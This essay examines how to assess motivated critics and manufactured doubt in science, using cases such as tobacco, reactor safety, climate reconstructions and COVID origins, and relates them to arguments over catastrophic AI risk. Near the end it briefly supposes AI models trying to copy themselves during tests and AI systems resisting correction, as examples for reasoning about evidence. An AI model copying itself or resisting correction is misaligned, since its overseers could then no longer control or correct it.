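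Their own account uses the idea of inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Dissent from a hypothesis does more harm than good to knowledge, Biddle and Leuschner argue, if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards.
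3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Specialists have to judge the second condition. Some industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like oestrogen, used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. A toxicologist would see at once that using this strain made a reassuring result more likely and broke the field's rule about choosing test animals. Economists and public health officials are better placed to judge the other three conditions.

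The tobacco campaign meets all four conditions, but some equally clear cases don't. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, threaten drug companies' profits, so their dissent doesn't protect producers. These cases make Biddle and Leuschner's account less useful, but don't refute it, because Biddle and Leuschner never said that it covers all bad dissent. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that skewed science and effective publicity together produce the harm, while severe consequences and outside agendas only make the harm easier to bring about.

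Judging dissent by its consequences also has a drawback. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* that challenged a core belief of conservation biology. *The Science Police*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a reviewer thought the paper's "large policy implications" raised the bar for acceptance. Something similar may have happened during the pandemic. Health experts played down masks to save them for hospital staff, and some scientists dismissed the idea of a laboratory leak because it might encourage xenophobia. *Inconvenient truth and inductive risk in Covid-19 science* finds it plausible that both groups were adjusting their standards of evidence to suit the consequences. If the public discovers this, it has less reason to believe the same experts next time. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* concludes that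 individual scientists shouldn't have the job of weighing social consequences.

Boaz Miller keeps the concern with consequences but replaces the conditions about producers. For him, dissent is inappropriate if it fails any one of three requirements:

- Political legitimacy: the dissenting view came about, and entered policy, through a legitimate process. This might rule out massive lobbying, for example.
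- Fairness: if the view is wrong, the harm doesn't fall unjustly on some groups.
- Workable thresholds: the standard of evidence allows meaningful conclusions and doesn't rule out an unwelcome result in advance.

Miller leaves the first two to ethicists, political philosophers and ordinary politics, but scientists have to judge the third. He describes an industry researcher who fed ladybirds on genetically modified corn and saw nearly all of them die after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. A reader can spot this without knowing the researcher's motives, as long as both experiments are public.

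The other two requirements are less convincing as tests of an objection, because a company can lobby hard for a view that happens to be true. Miller would reply that values enter into scientific claims, so claims that rest on bad value judgments are flawed. That may hold for a decision about how much evidence of safety to demand, but lobbying doesn't change whether a power station has a network connection.

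Miller also considers disputes in which the two sides disagree about what would cause the harm. AIDS denialists, for example, say the drugs make patients ill, so they think treatment is the unfair risk. In such cases he recommends relying on the view more likely to be based on knowledge. A consensus is probably based on knowledge if its members mean the same things by their terms, several independent methods support it, and it includes people with different politics, backgrounds and employers.

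### Weinel's criteria and the Mbeki case

Weinel, a sociologist at Cardiff, asks whether policymakers should treat a dispute as a real scientific controversy, not which side is right. He imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer. He issues a press release, newspapers find kiwi eaters with cancer, and worried citizens campaign for a ban. To explain why a government would be foolish to fund an inquiry, Weinel proposes four criteria, and he calls a controversy counterfeit if it fails any of them.

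| Criterion | What to ask | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual continuity | Does the claim try to fit with existing science as far as it can? | Most people with some scientific education |
| Expertise of the originator | Did the person who started the dispute learn the subject from specialists or through long practice? | An official or journalist who finds out whom the person has worked with |
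| Constitutive work | Is there research or systematic observation behind this particular claim? | Anyone able to compare the claim with the paper cited for it |
| Explicit argument | Are experts still arguing about it? | Specialists, or an official with a good review of the literature |

The third criterion is the easiest to use. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield told a press conference that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, but his published study of 12 children stated that it had not proved an association. Weinel accepts that Wakefield knew enough about the subject to pass the second criterion. The claim fails the third because his research didn't support it, which a careful reader could have discovered that week. Weinel adds that scientists were still free to investigate the link, since his criteria apply only to policy.

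His main example is Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa. A trial published in 1994 showed that the drug AZT cut mother-to-baby transmission of HIV by about two-thirds, and later trials found that shorter courses also worked, though less well. In October 1999 Mbeki told parliament that a "large volume of scientific literature" alleged the drug was dangerously toxic, and urged members to read it on the internet. He had seen a manuscript by a lawyer who quoted only the research on AZT's risks, and apparently also websites run by people who deny that HIV causes AIDS. He consulted a few scientists briefly and stayed in touch only with those who agreed with him. The government resisted until July 2002, when the Constitutional Court ordered it to lift its restrictions in public hospitals on nevirapine, another drug that prevents such transmission.

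Weinel judges the controversy counterfeit under the second criterion because Mbeki had read papers without learning from specialists which of them mattered. That reasoning is uncomfortable, since Mbeki's lack of training has no bearing on whether AZT is toxic, and a president should be able to ask about a drug's safety. Weinel's other findings are more persuasive. After a long search, he found only one peer-reviewed paper concluding that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits, and it appeared the month after Mbeki's speech.

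Weinel roughly estimates that the delay led to 105,000 babies being infected, assuming 70,000 infections a year for three years, half of which the drug would have prevented. Furman puts the avoidable deaths from the government's wider rejection of AIDS science at 330,000. Weinel doesn't offer his own explanation for Mbeki's actions, but he prefers James Myburgh's, which links the dispute to the government's interest in Virodene, a supposed South African cure for AIDS. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think Mbeki distrusted mainstream scientists because he suspected them of racism. If they are right, he may have been entirely sincere, and a test for bad faith would have missed one of the most harmful cases on record.

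Weinel would not have objected if Mbeki had said the country couldn't afford the drug, or shouldn't depend on foreign companies. Those are political reasons, which voters can argue about. By presenting the decision as a scientific question, Mbeki avoided that argument.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for an outsider to apply. In the early 1990s Joseph Weber, whose claim to have detected gravitational waves had failed years before, lobbied Congress against paying for a new kind of detector. He said his own, much cheaper kind was just as sensitive, and he had two published papers to support this. Other physicists had rejected his calculations at conferences during the 1980s but had put almost nothing in print. One of them published a refutation in 1992, mainly for Congress to see. An official who only counted papers would have thought the dispute was still unresolved.

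### Dissent from what?

Weinel's fourth criterion depends on an expert consensus, as do the other accounts. Biddle and Leuschner define dissent as objecting to a conclusion, "especially one that is widely held". Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, write that policymakers should begin from the mainstream consensus. There is no such consensus on the catastrophic-risk claim, as the spread of answers in surveys of AI researchers shows.

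Applying the tests anyway gives strange results. In 2009, when a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems, most of the field ignored the few writers who warned about it. A government applying Weinel's fourth criterion would have ignored them as well. Both the warnings and the objections would now pass, because prominent researchers are openly arguing about them.

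Biddle and Leuschner's conditions have a different problem. Nothing is worse than extinction, so any objection to a warning about it automatically meets the first condition. An advocate could use this to make every critic look dangerous. The second condition ought to prevent that, but no field has established standards for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can show that a critic has broken them. It is also doubtful that the fourth condition is met, because although AI companies would keep most of the profits from going ahead, their owners would die with everyone else in an extinction.

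These tests can still help with narrower questions on which specialists agree. Someone who told a legislature in late 2026 that language models can't do simple arithmetic would be reviving a settled dispute, and applying Weinel's criteria would show this.

### Signs in what people do

For the wider claim, a reader can look for conduct that would be suspicious on either side:

- Repeating a claim after someone has answered it, without mentioning the answer.
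- Refusing to say what evidence would change one's mind.
- Demanding proof from one side only.
- Hiding who paid for the work.

No single sign proves that a critic is manufacturing doubt, because honest critics can show the same signs. Suppose that one critic in 20 belongs to a paid campaign, and that 80% of campaigners keep repeating claims that have already been answered, while 40% of honest critics do. Seeing a critic do this raises the chance that they are a campaigner from 5% to only about 10%. Hidden sponsorship is much stronger evidence. If half of campaigners conceal a sponsor and only 2% of honest critics do, finding a concealed sponsor raises the chance from 5% to about 57%. These figures are invented, but they show why readers should give more weight to signs that honest critics rarely show.

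The third sign needs the most care because putting the burden of proof on one side isn't always wrong. Miller points out that a society may reasonably treat a chemical as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Anyone who puts the burden on one side should say so and explain why.

Steven Pinker's November 2026 essay against Scott Alexander, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, shows some of these signs. Pinker repeats his point about the nature of intelligence, although Alexander had already replied to it. He also dismisses numerical estimates of the risk, but calling most doom scenarios preposterous is a judgment about probability too, with no better track record. But he has made predictions about AI that were specific enough to be proved wrong, which people who want to keep a question open forever try to avoid. He would earn more credit if the failures had made him less confident. His motives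 are not hidden either, since he made much of the argument under his own name in a 2018 book.

Dario Amodei's warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* does slightly better. His forecast about AI agents taking over the internet has a deadline, so readers will know by September 2027 whether anything like that has happened. But he says only that agents might be able to do it, so the forecast could not be proved wrong just because no takeover occurred. In the second part of the essay, he names things that affect the danger, such as how well developers can look inside a model, and outside evaluators could measure some of them. Asking an industry to slow down because of a possible disaster puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but he gives his reasons. He also has a huge financial stake, which is publicly known.

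Neither essay looks manufactured. The signs are more likely to expose an organised campaign, such as a network of accounts that hide who pays them.

Even strong signs of manufactured doubt only help a reader decide how much time to spend on a critique. A commenter on the essay *Assume Bad Faith* suggests asking, before making a long argument, whether a good one would change the other person's mind. If not, a private exchange is probably pointless, but a public answer may still help. Oreskes told the Sydney Review of Books that when a hostile man questioned her at a talk, she thought others in the audience might honestly be wondering the same thing. However, Aird (2025) warns in *On the Perils of Engaging* that engaging with a bad challenge can harm onlookers. One obvious danger is that they take the reply as a sign that the question is still open. A researcher can limit both this risk and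 the time spent by writing one careful answer, posting it where anyone can find it, and linking to it whenever the challenge is repeated.

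## Motivated critics in four past disputes

Scientists and officials have often had to answer critics with obvious motives, and in some of those disputes we now know how good the criticism was. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who advised the tobacco industry, was wrong about smoking. Opponents of nuclear power and people who doubted the evidence for global warming were both right about some things and overstated others. The dispute over the origin of the COVID-19 virus is still open.

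### Smoking and lung cancer

Fisher founded much of modern statistics, including the practice of assigning treatments at random in experiments. He was a smoker, and in July 1957 a health minister told Parliament that Fisher was one of the scientific consultants to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee (Hansard, 1957). Stolley's *When Genius Errs* suggests that his smoking, his consulting, and personal and professional conflicts may have influenced his views on lung cancer.

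By 1958, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had found that cigarette smokers were more common among about 1,500 lung cancer patients than among a similar number of other patients. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were correlated but gave three possible explanations. Smoking might cause the cancer, an early stage of the cancer might make people smoke because a cigarette comforts someone with a slight inflammation, or something else might cause both. An experiment that chose smokers at random would settle the matter, but researchers cannot order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day.

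Fisher thought the most likely explanation was a common cause, and that genes were the obvious candidate. Inbred strains of mice differ in the cancers they get, and he guessed that people differ genetically in whether they take to cigarettes or pipes. Doll and Hill's first study also gave him some support, because inhaling was less common among the cancer patients than among the others, which is odd if smoke harms the lungs. He asked for one study of inhaling and another of whether smokers and non-smokers differ genetically. Both requests were sensible, whoever was paying him. His complaint that campaigners were planting fear in "perhaps a hundred million smokers" was partly a value judgment about how much evidence a public warning needs.

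In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, took the hidden factor seriously and worked out what it would have to be like. Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. Let r be the risk of lung cancer without the factor, and r + d the risk with it. Then:

- the risk among smokers is r + p₁d
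- the risk among non-smokers is r + p₀d
- the relative risk that researchers observe is (r + p₁d) / (r + p₀d)

If nobody without the factor gets lung cancer, r is 0 and the relative risk is p₁/p₀. If r is more than 0, it adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which brings the result closer to 1. So the relative risk can't exceed p₁/p₀. To produce the observed relative risk, the hidden factor must be at least that many times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

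Doll and Hill's data gave a relative risk of about nine, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). For Fisher's gene to explain this, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it if 10% of non-smokers did. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried it, more than 100% of smokers would have to, which is impossible.

Those figures also assume that the gene is necessary for lung cancer. If it only multiplied the risk by 20, and 5% of non-smokers had it, then 87% of smokers would need to have it, which is 17 times the share among non-smokers. According to a later formula in the textbook, a factor that is *m* times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by *n* can produce a relative risk of at most mn/(m + n − 1). To reach nine with *m* and *n* equal, both have to be about 17.5. They would have to be larger still for heavy smokers, whose relative risk is about 60. *Cornfield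 on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) gives that figure.

Researchers did look for such a factor. One study asked people whether they ever felt like smashing things for no good reason. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, reports that 18 of 903 smokers answered "very often", compared with 7 of 903 non-smokers. By this measure, bad temper was about 2.6 times as common among smokers, a difference far too small to explain a ninefold risk.

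The bound doesn't refute Fisher by itself. If half of all men smoke and a gene is nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, then 90% of the men who carry it smoke. Such a gene would be remarkable but not impossible. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes, similarly says that large hidden factors can exist but that it is difficult to think of likely ones.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of Fisher's genetic explanation in the 1950s mainly to the rise in lung cancer over a few decades, which was too fast to result from changes in a population's genes. Fisher had put the rise down to better diagnosis and city life. He also noted that lung cancer was increasing faster in men, although smoking had increased more among women. But the disease takes decades to develop, and women's rates climbed steeply later. A 1996 study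 of identical twins, only one of whom smoked in each pair, found more lung cancer among the smokers.

Pointing out that Fisher was a paid tobacco consultant would have achieved much less than the bound did. A reader who dismissed him for that reason would still have had no answer to an unpaid statistician with the same objection, and Fisher told an American audience that leading statisticians in the United States shared his doubts. The bound applies to any hidden factor, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It also distinguishes strong cases of the objection from weak ones, because even a weak hidden factor can explain a small relative risk, while discounting the objection for Fisher's motive would have treated all cases alike.

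Cornfield's side also made mistakes. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, could not believe that smoking caused so many illnesses, and asked, "What disease does cigarette smoking not cause?" Cornfield and colleagues replied that relative risk was the right measure for judging causes, and that lung cancer stood out by that measure. In one American study, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.7 times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary heart disease at only 1.7 times the rate. Yet heart disease accounted for far more of the extra deaths among smokers, 363 a year per 100,000 men compared with 94 for lung cancer.

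Poole thinks the arguments for preferring relative risk were flawed, and that people would have noticed sooner if Cornfield had been on the wrong side. For example, bad temper is common enough among smokers to explain a relative risk of 1.7, so it looked like a possible explanation for heart disease. But in the notation above, the *difference* in risk between smokers and non-smokers is (p₁ − p₀)d, and d can't be more than 1. Bad temper was only 1.2 percentage points more common among smokers, while their extra risk of dying from heart disease in the American study was 1.3 points. So temper couldn't have explained the extra risk even if every bad-tempered man had died of heart disease. Poole suspects that overlooking the risk difference delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General first stated without qualification in 1979.

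Berkson was wrong about smoking and lung cancer, but he correctly saw that either the studies had a serious fault or smoking caused many diseases. Fisher was also wrong, though epidemiologists still use the method that Cornfield developed to answer him.

### The safety of nuclear reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published WASH-1400, a study of reactor safety. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, tried to estimate the chance of a serious accident. There had been almost no such accidents to count, so the team traced chains of failures, such as a pipe breaking and then a pump failing to start, gave each step a probability and combined the results. They put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

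Nobody had done such a study before. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that Stephen Hanauer, an official who supported the idea, had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against the expansion of nuclear power and published its own review, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). The study's supporters had a stake as well. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had ordered the work, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Supporters widely quoted the study's Executive Summary as showing that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979).

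Critics objected that the team had too little data, made errors in its calculations, and let few outsiders check the work. They also thought it was misleading to compare reactor accidents with familiar dangers. Opponents of nuclear power had a strong motive to raise these objections, but a statistician could check most of them.

The NRC appointed a review group in July 1977, after letters from Congressman Morris Udall and others (NRC, 1979). Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara, chaired the group. Its seven members included Walter Loewenstein, who worked for the electricity industry's research institute, and Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had publicly criticised the study. They finished their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, in September 1978.

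The committee accepted the complaints about peer review and the Executive Summary. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the members were also sure Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions". But the committee commended the method and rejected the claim that the whole approach was worthless. It also did not accept that the study had made reactors look safer than they were, because it had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk.

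The finding about uncertainty matters because a government might reasonably accept a risk if the estimate is reliable but refuse it if the estimate could be far too low. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a country with 70 reactors should expect a core melt about once in 290 years. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, the interval might be as short as 57 years, and if it could be wrong by a factor of 50, the interval might be under six years.

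On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary of WASH-1400 and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told NRC staff to send out the study in future only with a copy of the Lewis report. However, the NRC said in a letter that year that it hadn't withdrawn its support for WASH-1400 as a whole.

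The industry's research institute agreed with Lewis on most points. But its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the risk figures were probably too pessimistic, and couldn't be too optimistic by more than a factor of four. The institute represented electricity companies, so one would expect it to say this, just as one would expect the Union of Concerned Scientists to stress the danger.

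Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By then, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 years combined. If the chance of a melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one by that time was about 2%. If it was 1 in 2,000, the chance was about 18%. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely under the higher figure, which is substantial evidence from a single event. Little radiation escaped, so the accident didn't show that the consequences of a melt would usually be severe.

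The accident also supported the method. It began with a stuck valve and a gradual loss of coolant, which the operators misunderstood. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers when regulators were more worried about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The critics were right about the uncertainty and the summary, but the technique they attacked became a standard tool for regulating reactors. Knowing that they opposed nuclear power wouldn't have helped anyone predict which of their objections would turn out to be right.

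### The temperature record

In 1998 and 1999 the climate scientist Michael Mann and two colleagues used tree rings and other natural records to estimate past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere. Their longest graph covered a thousand years and showed a slow decline in temperature followed by a sharp rise in the twentieth century, so people called it the "hockey stick".

The best-known critics of the "hockey stick" temperature graph were Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining industry, and Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph with ties to a free-market think tank. Opponents could easily point to those connections. McIntyre and McKitrick made a similar complaint in their *Presentation to the National Academy of Sciences Expert Panel* (2006), where they said that some of the experts reviewing the dispute were close to people who strongly opposed the two critics.

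McIntyre and McKitrick's main objection was statistical. Mann's team had reduced a large number of tree-ring series to a few patterns using principal components analysis, which gives more weight to series that vary a lot. Statisticians normally measure how far each series varies from its own average over the whole period, but Mann's team measured from its twentieth-century average. This gave extra weight to series that behaved differently in the twentieth century than in earlier ones, because they seemed to vary more. McIntyre and McKitrick showed that this tended to produce a hockey-stick shape even from random data with no underlying trend.

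Joe Barton demanded Mann's records in his letter. Sherwood Boehlert, the House Science Committee chair and a member of the same party, called that a "misguided and illegitimate investigation", according to Encyclopedia.pub. He asked for a National Research Council panel to examine the science instead. Boehlert's approach was much more useful because it produced findings that both sides could check.

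The panel published *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* in June 2006. Its members agreed that the statistical procedure had a fault, but found that correcting it made little difference to the result. Other researchers had meanwhile published papers pointing to errors in McIntyre and McKitrick's analysis.

The panel had high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years, according to the National Academies' *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006). It had less confidence in estimates for 900 to 1600, and even less in the claim that 1998 was the warmest year in a millennium. Each side could therefore find something to quote. RealClimate (2006), a blog Mann had helped found, quoted a passage saying that an array of later evidence supported his basic conclusion.

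The critics had found a real error, but it didn't justify the conclusion many people drew from it. The National Academies pointed out that reconstructions of the distant past were not the primary evidence for human-caused warming. Anyone who had written out the argument for that warming as numbered premises would have seen that it could stand without the hockey stick graph.

The thermometer record, which covers recent centuries, is a separate question. Some sceptics thought it exaggerated warming because weather stations were in growing cities or bad locations, or because scientists had selected and adjusted the data. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who shared some of these doubts and had publicly criticised the hockey stick, started the Berkeley Earth project in 2010 to check the record. Its funding included $150,000 from a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist with large oil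 interests.

Muller's team used records from far more stations than earlier groups had, and tested each of the sceptics' explanations. In 2011 they reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, almost exactly what the established groups had found. Cities and badly placed stations had little effect on the measured trend. The following year Muller wrote in the *New York Times* that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

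A result like this is especially persuasive because neither Muller's earlier doubts nor the Koch money would have encouraged it. But how much more persuasive it is depends on how sceptical Muller really was, and some climate scientists thought he had only confirmed what they already knew. Readers could check the result without trusting him, because the team published its data and computer code.

Berkeley Earth's results didn't persuade everyone. Anthony Watts, a weather blogger who had argued that badly placed stations inflated the warming figures, said beforehand that he would accept whatever the project found, but he objected to its methods when the results came out. The project had answered his objection about the stations, but he and Muller hadn't agreed in advance on exactly how to test it.

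### The origin of SARS-CoV-2

In early 2020 most virologists thought the COVID-19 virus had passed to people from animals. Others suspected it had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. The most prominent people to suspect a leak were President Trump and his allies, who had an obvious interest in blaming China for the pandemic.

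Many people dismissed the idea that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory partly because of who was proposing it. When Senator Tom Cotton asked in February 2020 whether it might have, the *Washington Post* said in a headline that he was repeating a conspiracy theory that experts had already debunked. The newspaper corrected the story in 2021 because nobody had established where the virus came from. By then, more scientists had begun asking the same question, which had been just as reasonable when Cotton asked it.

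Some people who dismissed a laboratory origin had a motive too. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in the *Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" about the virus. Peter Daszak, who organised it, headed EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had run a project on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan institute, according to NPR's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary'* (2026). The signatories declared no competing interests, and the journal published a fuller disclosure the next year. Readers should have had that information in 2020, although it didn't make a laboratory origin any more likely.

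A group of virologists also argued against the lab-leak theory on scientific grounds. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", their March 2020 paper, argued from the virus's genetic sequence that a laboratory origin was implausible. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) complains that health officials used the paper to discredit the theory. Scientists who relied on the paper's reasoning weren't dismissing anyone by association, but the paper's conclusion was stronger than its limited evidence could justify.

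Charges of motive continued in July 2026, when Senator Rand Paul released notes that Anthony Fauci, then head of the US institute for infectious diseases, had apparently made during the pandemic. NPR reports that Paul accuses Fauci of covering up evidence for a leak. Fauci's lawyers say Paul has built "a personal brand" around having him prosecuted. According to the notes, scientists on a call on 1 February 2020 were not in "total agreement" about the virus's origin. According to later notes, Fauci was almost certain it came from animals but kept an open mind.

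The change in Fauci's notes is consistent with a scientist learning more as evidence came in. It also shows that experts disagreed in private just before some of their colleagues told the public that only conspiracy theorists had doubts. An honest statement at the time would have been that an animal origin looked more likely but nobody had ruled out a leak.

Most of the published evidence now points to animals as the source of the virus. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two studies from 2022 which found that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. A 2024 study found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible wildlife in the same part of the market. Michael Worobey, who worked on all three studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a cluster would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak. But nobody has found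 an infected animal from the market, and critics say early investigators were more likely to notice patients with a link to it. Some American intelligence agencies favour a leak, with low to moderate confidence.

After more than three years of work, 27 experts advising the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested COVID-19 had an animal origin. But according to WHO (2025), China hadn't handed over hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale, or information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories. In February 2026, 23 of the 27 experts repeated their view in *Nature*. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, they wrote that there could be no certainty without more data.

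Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from public facts. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, calculates that the odds strongly favour a research-related origin. The facts he counts as important include the type of virus, the city, the lack of any known earlier host and two features of the genetic sequence, but not the cluster of cases around the market, which is central to Worobey's argument. Readers comparing these calculations should therefore check what evidence each one uses before looking at the final odds. An animal origin has more support for now, but a research-related origin, which people ridiculed in 2020, remains a legitimate hypothesis.

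### How the four compare, and where AI risk differs

Most of the critics were right about something, but it was usually narrower than what they wanted to prove. The table also shows what helped other people judge each objection or stopped them from judging it.

| Dispute | What the critics got right | What helped or prevented a judgment | Position with AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | A correlation doesn't prove a cause | Large relative risks in repeated studies | No catastrophes to count, though researchers can run experiments on models |
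| Reactors | The uncertainty was much larger than the study stated | A mixed panel reviewed the calculations | Similar estimates, but far fewer failure records |
| Temperature | One statistical procedure was faulty | Researchers could repeat the work with several kinds of data | Many tests are public, but the strongest models often aren't |
| SARS-CoV-2 | A laboratory origin deserved investigation | China withheld important data | Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems |

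We can't infer from these four cases how often motivated critics are right, because the cases are not a random sample. They are famous, well-documented disputes with prominent accusations of motive. One could pick four disputes with motivated critics who were all wrong, such as the companies that defended leaded petrol, or who were all right, such as the trade unions that warned about asbestos. Even if the sample had been random and two of the four critics had been right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

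To find a real base rate, researchers would need to choose a field and a period, list every objection from someone with a stake, and have judges decide which were sound without knowing who made them. They would also have to decide how to score McIntyre and McKitrick, who were right about a procedure and wrong about its importance.

The smoking dispute is the hardest to compare with the claim of catastrophic AI risk, because nobody can observe thousands of worlds that built superintelligence and thousands that didn't. But Cornfield's reasoning can help with narrower questions. Suppose that models trained by a new method try to copy themselves in 30% of tests, compared with 5% for older models. A critic attributes the whole difference to hints in some of the test instructions. If the critic is right, hints must have been at least six times as common in the new models' tests. Researchers can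 check this by counting the tests that contained hints, regardless of who employs the critic.

Reactor safety is a closer match because Rasmussen's team, like people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, multiplied the probabilities of steps towards a disaster that had not happened. The engineers had records of how often valves and pumps fail, but no comparable records exist for how likely an AI system is to resist correction, or how likely people are to fail to stop it. If experts could greatly understate their uncertainty about reactors, estimates of AI risk probably need much wider ranges.

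Muller could repeat the work of climate scientists because he could get the temperature records. Outsiders often can't rerun an AI company's safety tests on an unreleased model, whether they are critics of AI risk arguments who doubt the results or people who think the results are too reassuring. Their situation is closer to the dispute over SARS-CoV-2, in which the party holding the evidence has reasons not to share it. But governments have more power over AI companies than the World Health Organization has over China, because they can require companies in their own countries to keep records and admit inspectors.

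AI also changes much faster than the subject of any of these disputes. Tobacco smoke affected the lungs in much the same way in 1996 as it had in 1950, so a study didn't go out of date while people argued about it. But a developer may replace an AI model within months of a careful test. Critics and advocates will need tests they can repeat on each new model, or they will agree about a system only after a newer one has replaced it.

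## How scientific disputes end and why some do not

The dispute over smoking and lung cancer ended, but the one over the origin of COVID-19 has gone on for nearly seven years. People who study controversies call the end of a dispute its closure, however it comes about. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), points out that the word covers final resolutions as well as endings that fall short of the truth.

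### Kinds of closure

Beauchamp distinguished five kinds of closure. Vallverdú (2005) summarises them in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* as part of a history of the disputes over saccharin.

| Kind | What ends the dispute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence and reasoning show that one side is right | Saccharin gave rats bladder tumours. Researchers found that this happens by a process specific to rats, and in 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens. |
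| Consensus | The participants accept that the results are good enough, though no argument is conclusive | Ecologists who had quarrelled over how the number of species affects an ecosystem found common ground at a conference in Paris in 2000. |
| Procedure | People follow steps laid down in advance | In 1974 American psychiatrists voted to uphold their association's decision to stop listing homosexuality as a mental disorder. |
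| Natural death | People lose interest and move on to other questions | Biologists stopped arguing about whether living things contain a special vital force. |
| Negotiation | The parties agree on terms that each can accept | In 1986 American stove makers, environmental groups and officials negotiated limits on smoke from new wood stoves. |

According to *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems*, the Paris conference took place as the debate was becoming very acrimonious, and it led to two influential papers on what the field did and didn't know. One of the organisers wrote that account and had reason to think the conference went well. The psychiatrists' vote, one of the main cases in *Scientific controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987), decided what the association's manual would say, but it gave the roughly two in five voters on the losing side no new reason to change their minds.

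Ernan McMullin, a philosopher of science, classified endings by their cause. In McMullin (1981), in *The Rational and the Social*, he had already separated epistemic factors, which bear on whether a claim is true, from non-epistemic ones such as politics. According to Vallverdú, he went on to distinguish three endings:

- **Resolution** comes from epistemic factors. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays. An American visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed a vital prism from the apparatus in a dark room, and the French team went on reporting the rays as before.
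- **Closure**, in McMullin's narrower sense, comes from non-epistemic factors. When a government scientist told Theodore Roosevelt that saccharin was harmful, the president, whose doctor gave it to him daily, replied, "Anybody who says saccharin is injurious to health is an idiot."
- **Abandonment** happens when everyone involved forgets the dispute or dies. Vallverdú's example is the quarrel between Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi over whether the nervous system consists of separate cells or one continuous net.

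The Cajal and Golgi example is doubtful. Both men had died by 1934, before electron microscopes settled the question in Cajal's favour in the 1950s by showing gaps between nerve cells.

Vallverdú thinks both lists are too simple because a public controversy consists of several disputes, among researchers, regulators, politicians and citizens, which can end at different times and in different ways. European governments that had banned saccharin allowed it during both world wars, when sugar was scarce, and banned it again in between. Similarly, a law on advanced AI could end the argument in a legislature while researchers continued to disagree about the danger.

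### Four ways to study a controversy

How people study a dispute also affects what they notice about it. Vallverdú describes four approaches identified by Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, who had both been drawn into controversies they were studying.

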